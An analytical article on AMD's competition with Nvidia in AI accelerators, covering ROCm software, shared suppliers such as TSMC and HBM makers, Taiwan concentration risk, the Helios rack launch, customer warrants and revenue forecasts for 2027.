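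### CUDA, ROCm and the cost of switching

Nvidia's oldest advantage is software. Its CUDA platform includes a programming language, tools for finding errors and a large collection of ready-made routines. AMD's equivalent is ROCm. Most AI developers write in a framework such as PyTorch rather than using either platform directly. The framework passes the work to CUDA on an Nvidia chip or to ROCm on an AMD one, so an ordinary program can often move between them with few changes. AMD says that more than two million models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, run on ROCm without modification.

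Getting a model to run on an accelerator is easier than getting it to run fast. The best performance comes from kernels, which are short programs that tell the accelerator how to carry out one operation, and from the software that divides a model across many accelerators. Programmers have spent years tuning both for Nvidia's chips. If poor software slowed a gigawatt of Helios racks by 20%, the loss would be equivalent to switching off about 60,000 accelerators.

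AMD replies that ROCm is open source, so customers can inspect and fix it themselves, and that AI can now do much of the tuning. In July it announced ROCm.AI, a set of tools due in August. One of them, Hyperloom, rewrites kernels and tests the results without human help. AMD claims that, on the same hardware, ROCm.AI makes inference 3.3 times faster on average and training 2.4 times faster than the previous version, ROCm 7.

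Outside evidence suggests that the gap has shrunk. SemiAnalysis, which uses AMD's accelerators every day, once gave the company no chance of catching Nvidia. It now sees "a great chance of success" if AMD can fix its rack production and give its programmers enough machines. In March it reported that AMD had taken less than 30 days to make one large model, Kimi K2.5, respond up to 18 times faster. That is impressive, but the software must have been very poor at first to improve so much. On a newer model, MiniMax M3, AMD's current accelerators had caught up with the B200, an Nvidia chip from the generation before Rubin.

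Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, said the company used its AI model, Claude, to port the internal software that runs Claude to AMD hardware over a weekend. If an AI agent can do that, years of accumulated CUDA code protect Nvidia much less than they used to. But Anthropic has some of the best engineers and models in the world, so other companies may find this harder, and software that works must still be made fast and reliable.

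Nvidia can also use AI to write code. Between the June and November rounds of MLPerf Training, software changes made AMD's existing accelerators about 20% faster and Nvidia's 20% to 85% faster, according to Hardwareluxx. AMD's tools may be catching up in some areas while falling further behind in others.

AMD remains furthest behind in testing. Popular AI software changes every day, and any change can break or slow it on one company's chips. To prevent this, developers use automatic tests that block a change until it passes. AMD had hoped that by July, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, would have at least 90% as many of these tests for AMD chips as for Nvidia chips. Shan and colleagues reported that AMD missed the target after managers moved the team's test machines to other work. AMD had also planned to start nightly tests for the MI455X by then, but postponed them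 to October.

Helios makes this harder because its MI455X chips use different basic instructions from the MI355X, so AMD's programmers have to write and test many kernels for both. Rubin's instructions are very similar to those of the chips before it, so Nvidia can reuse more of its work.

How much the problems with AMD's software matter depends on the customer. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic can have their own engineers fix them, and a company buying hundreds of thousands of accelerators has good reason to do so. A bank or a hospital group that wants a few racks would rather buy a system that works on the first day. StorageReview, which is enthusiastic about Helios, still expects those customers to stay with Nvidia for now.

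More supplier capacity would not solve AMD's software problems. Even if AMD doubled the output of every packaging line and server factory in Taiwan, customers would still have to move their kernels from CUDA and find out why a model runs slowly. At most, the extra output would make it easier for AMD to keep some accelerators for its own programmers instead of selling them. According to Shan and colleagues, those programmers have less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that Nvidia's have.

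## How far AMD depends on suppliers it shares with Nvidia

Nvidia owns its software, but it buys wafers, packaging, memory and assembly from other companies, most of which also supply AMD. AMD described its own dependence on suppliers in the required risk disclosures of its June-quarter filing. TSMC makes all the wafers for AMD's CPUs and GPUs at 7 nanometres and below, including those for every CPU and accelerator in a Helios rack. AMD owned chip factories until 2009, when it spun them off as GlobalFoundries, which still makes most of the wafers for AMD's CPUs and GPUs on processes larger than 7 nanometres.

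AMD buys from some of its manufacturers through purchase orders rather than long-term contracts, so they do not have to supply anything beyond those orders. AMD warned that they could give their capacity to other customers, including its competitors, or raise prices at short notice. They could also demand "onerous prepayments" or stop deliveries. Only a few companies supply its memory, substrates and interposers, and some equipment and materials have a single supplier. AMD can also lose sales if parts it does not buy are unavailable, because customers need components from other companies to finish a Helios rack.

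Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list doesn't show how likely any of these events is. Estimates of how much each supplier provides to AMD and to Nvidia are more useful, though they come mostly from banks and the trade press rather than the suppliers.

### Advanced wafers

TSMC makes chips for both AMD and Nvidia but, in this generation, partly on different processes. It makes AMD's Venice and the computing chips of the MI450 Series on its 2-nanometre process, and Nvidia's Rubin accelerators and Vera CPUs on its 3-nanometre process. AMD has therefore competed more with Apple than with Nvidia for 2-nanometre wafers. But the other chips in each MI455X use the 3-nanometre process, so AMD needs 3-nanometre wafers too.

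Demand for 3-nanometre wafers already exceeds what TSMC's lines were built to make. *谁在抢CoWoS？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that UBS expects TSMC to run those lines at about 108% of capacity in 2026 and 109% in 2027. TSMC can exceed 100% by moving some manufacturing steps to other plants. UBS expects Nvidia's share of the 3-nanometre capacity to rise from 10% in 2026 to 30% in 2027, and Apple's to fall from 38% to 14%.

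SemiAnalysis forecasts that AI chips will take 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity in 2027, up from just under 60% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. UBS forecasts lower shares, 35% in 2026 and 72% in 2027, but also expects AI chips to displace phone chips.

SemiAnalysis blames TSMC for reacting slowly to the boom in AI data centres, which began in late 2022. TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. In July 2026 TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the shortage of advanced capacity was far larger than outsiders imagined, according to TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026). TSMC raised its planned capital spending for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, according to UDN's *整理包／產業景氣風向球…台積電法說會提了什麼？*.

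That money will take years to produce wafers. In September, supply-chain sources said that 2-nanometre and 3-nanometre capacity was still short and that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced production (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

In October Su said AMD needed "more advanced wafer capacity", according to AsiaOne's *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says* (2026). In November she said that some of AMD's supply chains could serve either PC or data-centre processors, and that AMD was planning for PC shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027, according to Arab48's *مبيعات مراكز البيانات تقفز 97% وتدفع نمو إيرادات "إيه إم دي* (2026). A weak PC market would therefore give AMD some room to make more server chips, at least where PC and server chips use the same process.

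### CoWoS packaging

In May, Su did not consider CoWoS capacity a "big concern" and called memory another pressure point. Eight weeks later, Wei called TSMC's CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" when discussing competition from Intel's EMIB packaging (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

The two remarks are compatible because Wei was talking about all of TSMC's customers and Su about the supply AMD was then getting. AMD also needed far less CoWoS in 2026 than it expected to need in 2027. The table below gives Morgan Stanley's July 2026 estimates of demand, as reported by 华尔街见闻. The bank counts in wafers because packagers join the chips on a wafer-sized base before cutting the packages apart. Its estimates include similar packaging by companies other than TSMC.

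| Demand for CoWoS-type packaging (thousands of wafers) | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780 | 1,200 |
| AMD | 130 | 530 |
| – Venice CPUs | 50 | 270 |
| – other AMD products, mainly accelerators | 80 | 260 |
| Broadcom | 300 | 484 |
| All large customers | 1,384 | 2,682 |
| **Nvidia's share** | **56%** | **45%** |
| **AMD's share** | **9%** | **20%** |

On these figures, AMD's share would double in a year, but more than half of its growth would come from Venice, most of which other companies would package. In August, Yang (2026) reported in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that the bank linked AMD's gain to demand for AI-agent processors. The gap in accelerators remains wide. Nvidia would need a little over 100,000 of its 2027 wafers for Vera and would use most of the other 1.1 million for accelerators, compared with AMD's 260,000.

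Forecasts of finished chips give a similar ratio. In July, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley expected AMD to get 240,000 CoWoS wafers from TSMC in 2027 and to ship 1.5 million MI450 Series accelerators, according to 聯合新聞網's *外資驚爆輝達、超微2027戰略地圖定錨！ 這些台廠躍升大贏家*. He expected Nvidia to ship nearly 7 million units of Rubin and its successor, Rubin Ultra.

By September the bank expected AMD to make only 1 million to 1.3 million, according to 聯合新聞網's *大摩：2028年AI半導體支出增幅將高於CSP資本支出增幅 看好二台廠*. AMD's own CPUs may be part of the reason. Packaging companies such as ASE were adding capacity slowly, so the bank expected TSMC to package some Venice CPUs on CoWoS-L lines that could otherwise have produced AI accelerators.

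Packaging more Venice CPUs elsewhere leaves more room on TSMC's packaging lines, but AMD benefits only if TSMC lets it keep that space for MI450s instead of offering it to Nvidia.

Forecasters disagree about how large the CoWoS shortage will be in 2027. In November the research arm of DIGITIMES estimated that customers would want 2.165 million wafers from TSMC in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Morgan Stanley expects TSMC's capacity to grow from 130,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 200,000 in 2027. If capacity rises steadily between those figures during 2027, TSMC could process about 1.98 million wafers, around 9% fewer than DIGITIMES expects customers to want. Another estimate in 华尔街见闻 puts the shortfall above 30%.

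AMD also faces more competition for SoIC, TSMC's chip-stacking technique. According to 莊 in *AI需求未降溫！大摩揭供應鏈真相*, Morgan Stanley expects SoIC capacity to rise from 14,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 40,000 a month at the end of 2027. Nvidia has reportedly booked a large part of that capacity.

### Substrates and memory

Comparable estimates for substrates are hard to find. AMD's three Taiwanese partners had already sold out of high-end substrates by May, according to Borecraft. Nvidia has long relied heavily on Ibiden, a Japanese company, so the two rivals may overlap less here than they do at TSMC. But further up the supply chain they share Ajinomoto, another Japanese company, which makes nearly all the insulating film that goes between the wiring layers of advanced substrates.

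AMD's money may help most with substrates, because substrate makers are much smaller than TSMC and need more help from customers to pay for a plant.

Memory is harder for AMD to influence. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large volumes for the leading accelerators, and Nvidia buys from all three. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to remain the largest buyer in 2027, with AMD, Google and Amazon's cloud business among the other buyers. The bank estimates that total HBM demand could reach 50.6 billion gigabits that year, or about 6.3 billion gigabytes.

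The shipment forecasts give a rough split of that total. At 432 gigabytes each, 1.5 million AMD accelerators would need about 650 million gigabytes, or 10% of the total. Seven million Nvidia accelerators would need 2 billion gigabytes, or 32%, if each had the 288 gigabytes of a standard Rubin. AMD's share is probably lower, because Meta's custom version has half the memory stacks and the bank has since cut its forecast.

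Helios's large memory attracts customers, but it also makes AMD more vulnerable to a memory shortage. AMD needs 50% more memory than Nvidia for each accelerator it sells. The 288-gigabyte version of the MI455X that AMD announced in November would help, because two standard MI455Xs use as much memory as three of the smaller version.

HBM also takes factory space away from ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis estimates that it needs about three times as much wafer capacity as standard memory, and that HBM4 could need nearly four times as much. That affects AMD's CPU business, because a server with a Venice CPU needs a lot of ordinary memory. Dominic Daninger, an executive at the server builder Nor-Tech, said in November that AMD's server processors were easy to get but 32-gigabyte memory modules were not, Arab48 reported.

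To secure more HBM, AMD signed a memorandum with Samsung in March, and Su held talks with both South Korean makers in October. Those talks produced no published figure for how much HBM AMD will receive.

### Can money buy an advantage from a shared supplier?

When AMD pays a shared supplier to expand, Nvidia can try to buy the new output. Whether Nvidia succeeds depends partly on how the supplier chooses between customers.

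If a supplier sells to the highest bidder, Nvidia will usually outbid AMD. Memory makers come closest to selling this way, and have raised prices sharply during the shortage. TSMC has been more restrained. Wei said in July that he envied the memory makers' gross margins of 86%, but that TSMC was happy with 68% and would not suddenly charge four or five times as much. In June, a Taiwanese brokerage expected TSMC to raise wafer prices for AI chips by about 10% in 2027, despite a forecast supply gap of 15% to 20%, according to 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*.

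TSMC charges less than its customers would pay, so it has to ration its output by something other than price. It can consider customers' past orders, their advance commitments and whether it believes their demand will last. This gives AMD a better chance of getting supply than an auction would. TSMC may also prefer not to depend on Nvidia alone.

Morgan Stanley's forecasts suggest that TSMC is making room for AMD. Even excluding Venice, AMD's CoWoS demand would more than triple between 2026 and 2027, while Nvidia's would grow by about half. Sharing suppliers with Nvidia has evidently not stopped AMD from planning to grow faster than Nvidia. But the forecasts may change, and the bank had already lowered the one for AMD's accelerators within two months.

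AMD is also responding by developing suppliers outside CoWoS. TSMC does not seem to mind, and Wei said it welcomed more companies into advanced packaging because customers would have more flexibility, according to 中央社's *台積電：先進封裝產能吃緊 樂見廠商投入新技術* (2026). TSMC also has a commercial reason to welcome them, because a customer that cannot package its chips will order fewer wafers, and every Venice processor that ASE packages still contains TSMC silicon.

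However, AMD also shares these suppliers with Nvidia. The brokerage reported that ASE was already handling Nvidia's Vera as well as Venice and Broadcom's switch chips. In November, DIGITIMES also forecast that Vera and Venice would both go to ASE and to Amkor, an American company with large packaging plants in South Korea. It expected CoWoS-type work at ASE and Amkor to reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times as much as in 2026. Nvidia therefore depends less on TSMC to package Vera than its use of CoWoS-R suggests, and AMD has a smaller lead in finding other packagers.

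AMD's position at PTI looks stronger, because Nvidia is not among the named customers that have booked PTI's panels for 2027. Nvidia is reportedly planning to use Intel's EMIB for Feynman, the accelerator generation after Rubin.

AMD and Nvidia also overlap in assembly. Wistron builds servers for both, and Su met the chairman of Foxconn (also known as Hon Hai), another of Nvidia's main manufacturers, during her October visit, according to UDN.

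AMD plans three to five years ahead, which gives suppliers more reason to build capacity. This can also affect who gets capacity first, because packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive after a supplier orders them. But it does not automatically give AMD priority over Nvidia, which can plan just as far ahead.

Committing early is riskier for AMD than for the much larger Nvidia. AMD warned in its filing that a fall in demand could leave it with excess inventory, particularly since it has paid some suppliers in advance. AMD can probably buy a larger share of its suppliers' output, but only where its contracts reserve that output and its forecasts are right.

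### The concentration in Taiwan

AMD's new packaging suppliers reduce its dependence on TSMC but not on Taiwan. China claims the island as its territory, has not ruled out using force to take it, and has rehearsed a blockade in military exercises. A blockade could stop production without damaging a factory, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and chipmakers there need memory from South Korea and materials from Japan.

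AMD could not sell from stock for long. At the end of June it had $2.3 billion of finished goods, enough for about six weeks at that quarter's rate of sales. Those goods included PC and game-console chips, so the supply of any one accelerator or server CPU might have run out sooner. AMD had another $5.3 billion of partly finished products, many of them presumably in Taiwan.

Earthquakes are a more frequent danger, though so far a much less costly one. A magnitude 6.4 earthquake in southern Taiwan in January 2025 cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion, or about nine hours of revenue at its rate in the second quarter of 2026. A stronger earthquake near one of TSMC's main sites could do far more damage, and AMD has no second source for the wafers it would lose.

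A long shutdown would stop Nvidia's production too, so it would not clearly favour either company. AMD could lose more ground to Intel, its main rival in server CPUs. Intel has large factories in the United States, Ireland and Israel, although it also buys some chips from TSMC.

A US trade agreement announced in January 2026 gives Taiwanese chipmakers another reason to build plants in the United States. Those that do can import some chips without paying US semiconductor duties, in amounts that depend on the capacity they build. In July TSMC said it would invest another $100 billion in Arizona, where it plans packaging plants and more factories for 2-nanometre and newer processes. It also had 13 plants under construction in Taiwan.

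AMD already faces a 25% US tariff on MI325 accelerators bound for China, because their export licences require the chips to be inspected in the United States first. Broader duties on Taiwanese chips would raise costs for both AMD and Nvidia, since both make their accelerators in Taiwan.

### Arizona, Samsung and the joint ventures

In October a reporter asked Su whether AMD and its Taiwanese partners had discussed plans for a supply interruption. Her answer, as UDN reported it, did not include a contingency plan. She said that geographic diversity was good for every company and that AMD encouraged its partners to spread out. She then called Taiwan "absolutely critical" to the global semiconductor supply chain and "very, very critical" to AMD.

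AMD's main alternative for wafers is TSMC's site in Arizona, which Su said was performing very well for AMD. AMD already uses the site and plans to make Venice there. But in September TSMC still had to fly wafers from Arizona to Taiwan because all its packaging capacity was on the island, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*. A blockade of Taiwan could therefore leave AMD unable to turn chips made in Arizona into accelerators.

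Samsung would give AMD a foundry independent of both TSMC and Taiwan. AMD already buys some programmable chips from it, and MarketWatch reported that the two companies had discussed using Samsung's most advanced process. Samsung also makes HBM, so AMD could negotiate for memory and wafers together.

Before Samsung could make the MI455X, however, AMD's engineers would have to lay out the circuits again and test the result, because each foundry has its own design rules. AMD warned that moving to a new manufacturer can delay products, lower yields or reduce performance. Wei made the same point about TSMC's competitors, saying that mass production was not like buying a bottle of milk at 7-Eleven. An agreement with Samsung would therefore help later products much more than the MI450 Series.

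Two joint ventures with Tongfu, both outside Taiwan, do most of AMD's packaging and testing. One is in Suzhou, China, and the other is in Penang, Malaysia. On 20 May, the day she landed in Taiwan, Su attended a ceremony in Suzhou to launch the second phase of an expansion there, DIGITIMES reported. A war over Taiwan would probably cut AMD off from Suzhou too, so Penang is the safer site. But AMD's partners for both EFB and CoWoS-L are Taiwanese, so its most complex products depend more on Taiwan for packaging than its products do overall.

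Even if TSMC made all the silicon for an MI455X in Arizona, it would still have to stack the computing chips in Taiwan and join them there to memory from South Korea or elsewhere. It would then mount the package on a substrate that probably also came from Taiwan. Sanmina could assemble the tray outside Taiwan. Venice has more options because Amkor is among the companies that can package it.

The first large change is likely to come in 2028, when Morgan Stanley expects TSMC's CoWoS capacity to grow by 60,000 wafers a month, mostly in Arizona. AMD might then be able to have an accelerator made and packaged in the United States, but it would still need regular shipments of substrates from Taiwan unless it found a source elsewhere.

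## Whether the gap has narrowed since May

AMD's data-centre revenue has recently grown slightly faster than Nvidia's. It rose 27% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Blackwood's *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (2026). Nvidia's rose 21% in the nearest quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Over the full year, Nvidia still grew faster, by 110% against AMD's 97%, and its lead in dollars more than doubled.

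### How to measure the gap

Accelerator revenue is the most direct measure of the gap, but neither company publishes it separately. AMD's data-centre segment combines accelerators with server CPUs, network cards and some smaller products. Nvidia's data-centre revenue also includes networking equipment and Vera CPUs.

Another approach is to count the hardware customers install. Counting accelerators can mislead, because Meta's custom version of the MI450 has half the computing chips of the standard one but would still count as one unit. Measuring in gigawatts avoids that problem but leaves out price. AMD could win many gigawatts of orders at low prices and remain far behind Nvidia in revenue.

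Profit pays for the next generation of chips and for reserving supplies. In the third quarter AMD's data-centre business kept about 34 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit, while Nvidia as a whole kept 67 cents. At those margins, AMD would have to sell nearly twice as much as Nvidia to earn the same profit.

Over the past year, Nvidia's lead over AMD widened in data-centre revenue but narrowed slightly in operating profit. A year ago, NVIDIA (2025) reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion, 11.8 times AMD's. By the latest quarter, it was 12.6 times AMD's. The ratio of Nvidia's operating profit to AMD's fell from about 28 to about 27 over the same period.

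### Two more quarters of results

The table compares AMD's data-centre revenue with Nvidia's total revenue, more than 90% of which now comes from data centres. Nvidia's quarters end about a month after AMD's. The last row uses both companies' forecasts.

| AMD's quarter | AMD data-centre revenue | Nvidia total revenue | Nvidia's as a multiple of AMD's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $4.3 billion | $57.0 billion | 13.1 | $52.7 billion |
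| Q1 2026 | $5.8 billion | $81.6 billion | 14.1 | $75.8 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $6.7 billion | $96.2 billion | 14.3 | $89.5 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $8.5 billion | $115.8 billion | 13.6 | $107.3 billion |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | $12.8 billion | $130 billion | 10.2 | $117.2 billion |

Nvidia's lead over AMD was still growing in the spring. The ratio of Nvidia's revenue to AMD's then fell in the third quarter, but only to about where it had been between the summer of 2025 and the following spring. The difference in dollars grew every quarter. Nvidia's lead also looks larger because its quarters end a month later than AMD's, and at its recent growth rate, an extra month of growth adds about 6% to its revenue.

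The fourth quarter should bring a much bigger change. AMD expects its data-centre revenue to grow by about half in three months, to roughly $12.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time* (2026). Nvidia's total revenue forecast of $130 billion includes an extra week. Without that week, and if 93% of the total again comes from data centres, Nvidia's data-centre revenue would be about $112 billion. The gap would then be $99 billion, the same as in the third quarter, and would stop growing in dollar terms for the first time in at least a year.

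AMD's data-centre revenue includes server CPUs, so it makes the company look closer to Nvidia in accelerators than it is. On its November call with analysts, AMD said its data-centre AI revenue would not overtake its server CPU revenue until the fourth quarter, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), which includes a Chinese transcript. AI products must therefore have brought in less than half of AMD's $8.5 billion data-centre revenue in the third quarter, or under $4.3 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was at least 25 times that. If AI products bring in more than half of AMD's data-centre revenue in the fourth quarter, the multiple will fall below 19.

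That would be a substantial gain in one quarter, and it would come from accelerators. Until then, CPUs accounted for much of the growth. Server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses each more than doubled in the third quarter, for which AMD had forecast growth of more than 80%. In the second quarter, Instinct sales also more than doubled from a year earlier, according to CRN's *AMD Q2 Earnings*, but US export controls had disrupted AMD's accelerator business in the year-earlier quarter.

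AMD's data-centre operating profit rose from $1.6 billion in the first quarter to $2.1 billion in the second and $2.9 billion in the third. Nvidia's operating profit in its latest quarter was $77.5 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). Hargreaves Lansdown says AMD's AI chips "carry slightly lower margins for now", so selling more of them will probably narrow the revenue gap faster than the profit gap. AMD expects its adjusted gross margin to fall from 56% to about 55% in the fourth quarter.

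Nvidia expects a larger fall, from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%. It is absorbing higher component costs to honour prices it has already agreed with customers, and plans to revise its prices in the next financial year. If Nvidia raises them, AMD could raise its own or undercut Nvidia more easily.

AMD's cash flow weakened even as its profits grew. Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell over the year from $1.5 billion to $0.6 billion, or from about 16% of revenue to about 4%. Much of the cash went into inventory for the Helios ramp, so it should return when customers pay for their racks. AMD also has more debt than it did in the spring, with $7.1 billion at the end of September, mostly from the August bonds, according to Infobae's *AMD prevé ingresos de 17.000 millones de dólares en el cuarto trimestre* (2026).

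### The Helios launch

In its May announcement, AMD said multi-gigawatt deployments of Helios would begin in the second half of 2026, in line with its earlier schedule. AMD (2025) had told investors the previous November that Helios would be available in the third quarter of 2026. In a March filing, it scheduled its first shipments to Meta for the second half of the year. By early May, it was planning a small initial volume in the third quarter and a larger ramp in the fourth, according to Futurum Group's *AMD Q1 FY 2026* (2026).

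AMD has broadly kept to that plan. Lisa Su said in November that AMD had begun shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter. Kovar reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (2026) that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online and were running their latest models on them. Su expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter as Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and others began shipping systems.

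SemiAnalysis warned in July that production was slow because the racks were hard to assemble. Su replied in November that Helios was ramping according to plan. Both can be true, since AMD had planned only a small volume for the third quarter. Shipping a few racks to each of five customers does not show that AMD's partners can build thousands.

It is also unclear how heavily customers were using the first racks. Hindustan Times' *AMD forecasts $17 billion fourth-quarter revenue* (2026) described the initial systems as being tested at Meta, a more cautious account than Su's. Meta had said in late October that its Helios racks were up and running, according to DonanımHaber's *AMD'nin veri merkezi gelirleri ikiye katlandı, hisseleri yükseldi* (2026). A customer can test a rack by running its own models on it, so the accounts may describe the same work.

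Neither AMD nor its customers have said how many racks are running. In March, before the launch, Negi (2026) reported for S&P Global that analysts on average expected AMD to ship about 258,000 accelerators from its MI400 family, which includes the MI450 Series, during 2026. That would be roughly one gigawatt across all of AMD's customers. AMD has begun the deployments it promised, but most of the gigawatts will have to come later.

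An analyst asked Su whether AMD's customers would have enough land and money to deploy the roughly 3 gigawatts they plan for 2027. She did not dispute the figure, and said AMD had planned the ramp jointly with its customers and knew which data centres the GPUs were going to. In July, AMD had said that OpenAI expected to bring Helios online from the fourth quarter, with deployments speeding up throughout 2027.

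Three gigawatts would require between 735,000 and 960,000 standard accelerators, depending on how much of the power goes to other equipment. Based on Morgan Stanley's forecasts, Nvidia will ship five to seven times as many Rubin and Rubin Ultra accelerators in 2027 as AMD will make in the MI450 Series. That lead is much smaller than Nvidia's lead in revenue, but the comparison leaves out Nvidia's older accelerators, which it still sells, and its large networking business.

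Nvidia's Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, more than twice the revenue of AMD's entire data-centre segment. Nvidia said its largest cloud customers took about a month to put the systems into production, half as long as for the previous generation. AMD has started selling complete racks, but it has not yet matched Nvidia's ability to produce and install them.

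### What the largest customers agreed to

OpenAI signed an agreement with AMD in October 2025, and Meta signed one in February 2026. In its June-quarter filing, AMD says each customer "intends to deploy up to" 6 gigawatts of its data-centre GPUs, which is weaker than a promise to buy them. The Meta deal is worth up to $60 billion over five years, according to Hindustan Times. That is about $10 billion a gigawatt if Meta takes all six.

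In its second-quarter results, AMD (2026) reported a new agreement with Anthropic for up to 2 gigawatts of MI450 Series GPUs in Helios racks. The two companies are also using Anthropic's Claude to improve AMD's software. Microsoft has agreed to deploy Helios at scale in its Azure cloud, but AMD has not said how many gigawatts that will involve.

None of these customers has chosen AMD over Nvidia outright. In 2025 Nvidia also announced a partnership under which OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Anthropic initially adopted one gigawatt of Nvidia capacity.

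OpenAI and Meta also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Each warrant covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent a share, so the shares are practically free. A warrant "vests" when its holder has met the conditions for earning the shares. Both vest in instalments, as follows:

- **Purchases.** The customer has to buy set amounts of AMD's Instinct GPUs. Meta earns its first instalment when AMD ships the first gigawatt, and the last only after buying 6 gigawatts, according to an AMD filing published by Boardroom Alpha. Purchases by Meta's affiliates, or by authorised companies buying only for Meta's benefit, also count.
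- **Share price.** AMD's shares have to reach set prices, which rise to $600 for Meta's last instalment. OpenAI's warrant also has share-price targets and further stock-performance conditions.
- **Technical and commercial conditions.** Even after an instalment vests, the customer has to meet other conditions before it can take the shares. AMD has not published them in detail.

OpenAI's warrant expires in October 2030 and Meta's in February 2031. No instalment of either warrant had vested by the end of June, when AMD had not yet begun shipping the MI450 Series in volume. If AMD ships only about one gigawatt to all its customers in 2026, Meta's first instalment will probably not vest until 2027.

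At $600 a share, the 160 million shares in Meta's warrant would be worth $96 billion, more than the $60 billion Meta might spend on GPUs. AMD would issue new shares to fulfill the warrants, reducing existing shareholders' stake in the company. If both warrants vested in full, OpenAI and Meta would together own about 16% of AMD.

Existing shareholders could still do well. AMD's shares were worth about $734 billion on the day of the Taiwan announcement, and the same shares would be worth about $980 billion at $600 each. The conditions therefore protect shareholders against giving away a large stake while the price stays low. However, a boom in CPUs, rather than AMD's deals with OpenAI and Meta, could lift the price past the same thresholds.

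AMD records the warrants as a liability and revalues it each quarter, which led to a $1.1 billion charge against its reported profit in the third quarter. AMD paid no cash and leaves the charge out of its adjusted profit, but shareholders will still bear a cost if the customers eventually take the shares.

### AMD's money in its customers' businesses

After June, AMD committed to invest up to $5 billion in an unnamed company, almost certainly Anthropic. Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, reported that AMD had committed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, and AMD announced its chip deal with Anthropic in July. This money is therefore separate from the Taiwan investment. In October, AMD also bought $1 billion of new shares in Meta.

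At the end of June, AMD had guaranteed its partners' rent on data-centre leases lasting up to 15 years, with a maximum exposure of $4.1 billion. It may receive warrants in return for a guarantee. A young cloud company can find it hard to lease a large building on its own credit, so AMD's guarantee may let it open a data centre it otherwise couldn't, presumably with AMD's chips inside.

After June, AMD also signed data-centre leases that will cost $9.5 billion over up to 16 years, beginning in 2027 and 2028. It did not say whether it would use the space itself or make it available to customers.

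One reasonable objection is that AMD is helping to pay for its own sales. Anthropic could use AMD's $5 billion to buy AMD's racks, and AMD would then report that money as revenue. Sales made this way are weaker evidence that customers prefer AMD to Nvidia. Hargreaves Lansdown makes a milder version of the point, writing that AMD's AI growth comes "with some strings attached" because some of its biggest customers receive rights to shares and a few buyers account for much of the growth.

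AMD has a partial answer, because at the price implied by the Meta deal, 2 gigawatts would cost Anthropic about $20 billion, four times what AMD has promised to invest. OpenAI and Meta earn their AMD shares only by buying chips, so the warrants work more like a volume discount than a loan. A discount alone also wouldn't justify filling a data centre with slow or unreliable racks, because they would waste the building and the electricity.

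Nvidia does the same thing on a much larger scale. Its stakes in other companies were worth $109.7 billion in October. Its maximum exposure under guarantees was $118 billion, including $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. If AMD didn't offer investments and guarantees too, it might lose customers to Nvidia because of financing rather than chips.

These arrangements could all fail together. If demand for AI computing fell, AMD would sell fewer accelerators just as its stakes in AI companies lost value and its partners struggled to pay their rent. Its suppliers would still expect payment for the capacity it had reserved. Nvidia faces the same danger but has far more profit to absorb the losses.

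### Forecasts for 2027

AMD expects revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%, in the fourth quarter of 2026, above the $16.2 billion analysts had expected. For 2027, Su forecast growth of more than 80%, compared with the 77% analysts had expected. AMD also expects data centres to bring in more than 80% of its revenue, up from 64% in the third quarter of 2026.

If AMD meets its fourth-quarter forecast, its revenue for 2026 will be about $52 billion. Growth of 80% would take it to $94 billion in 2027, including at least $75 billion from data centres. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in its next financial year, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. That would take it from about $424 billion to $741 billion.

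On these forecasts, the ratio of Nvidia's total revenue to AMD's data-centre revenue would fall from 12.5 to about 9.9, but the difference in dollars would grow from $390 billion to about $666 billion.

AMD now expects its server CPU revenue to double in 2027. In August it had expected growth of more than 70%. Su predicted in July that server CPU sales across the industry would reach about $220 billion in 2030, according to GamesBeat's *AMD CEO says data center revenue more than doubled year-over-year*. In the spring she had predicted about $120 billion. She put the accelerator market at about $1.4 trillion, more than six times as large, so even a dominant position in CPUs would not make up for a small share of accelerators.

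AMD has not published a revenue forecast for accelerators alone. In August, an analyst suggested that Instinct revenue would be about $30 billion in 2027, and Su replied that this was "probably too low", according to DIGITIMES's *AMD says US$30 billion estimate for 2027 Instinct revenue* (2026). In November, she said she expected AI revenue to grow even faster than she had expected in August.

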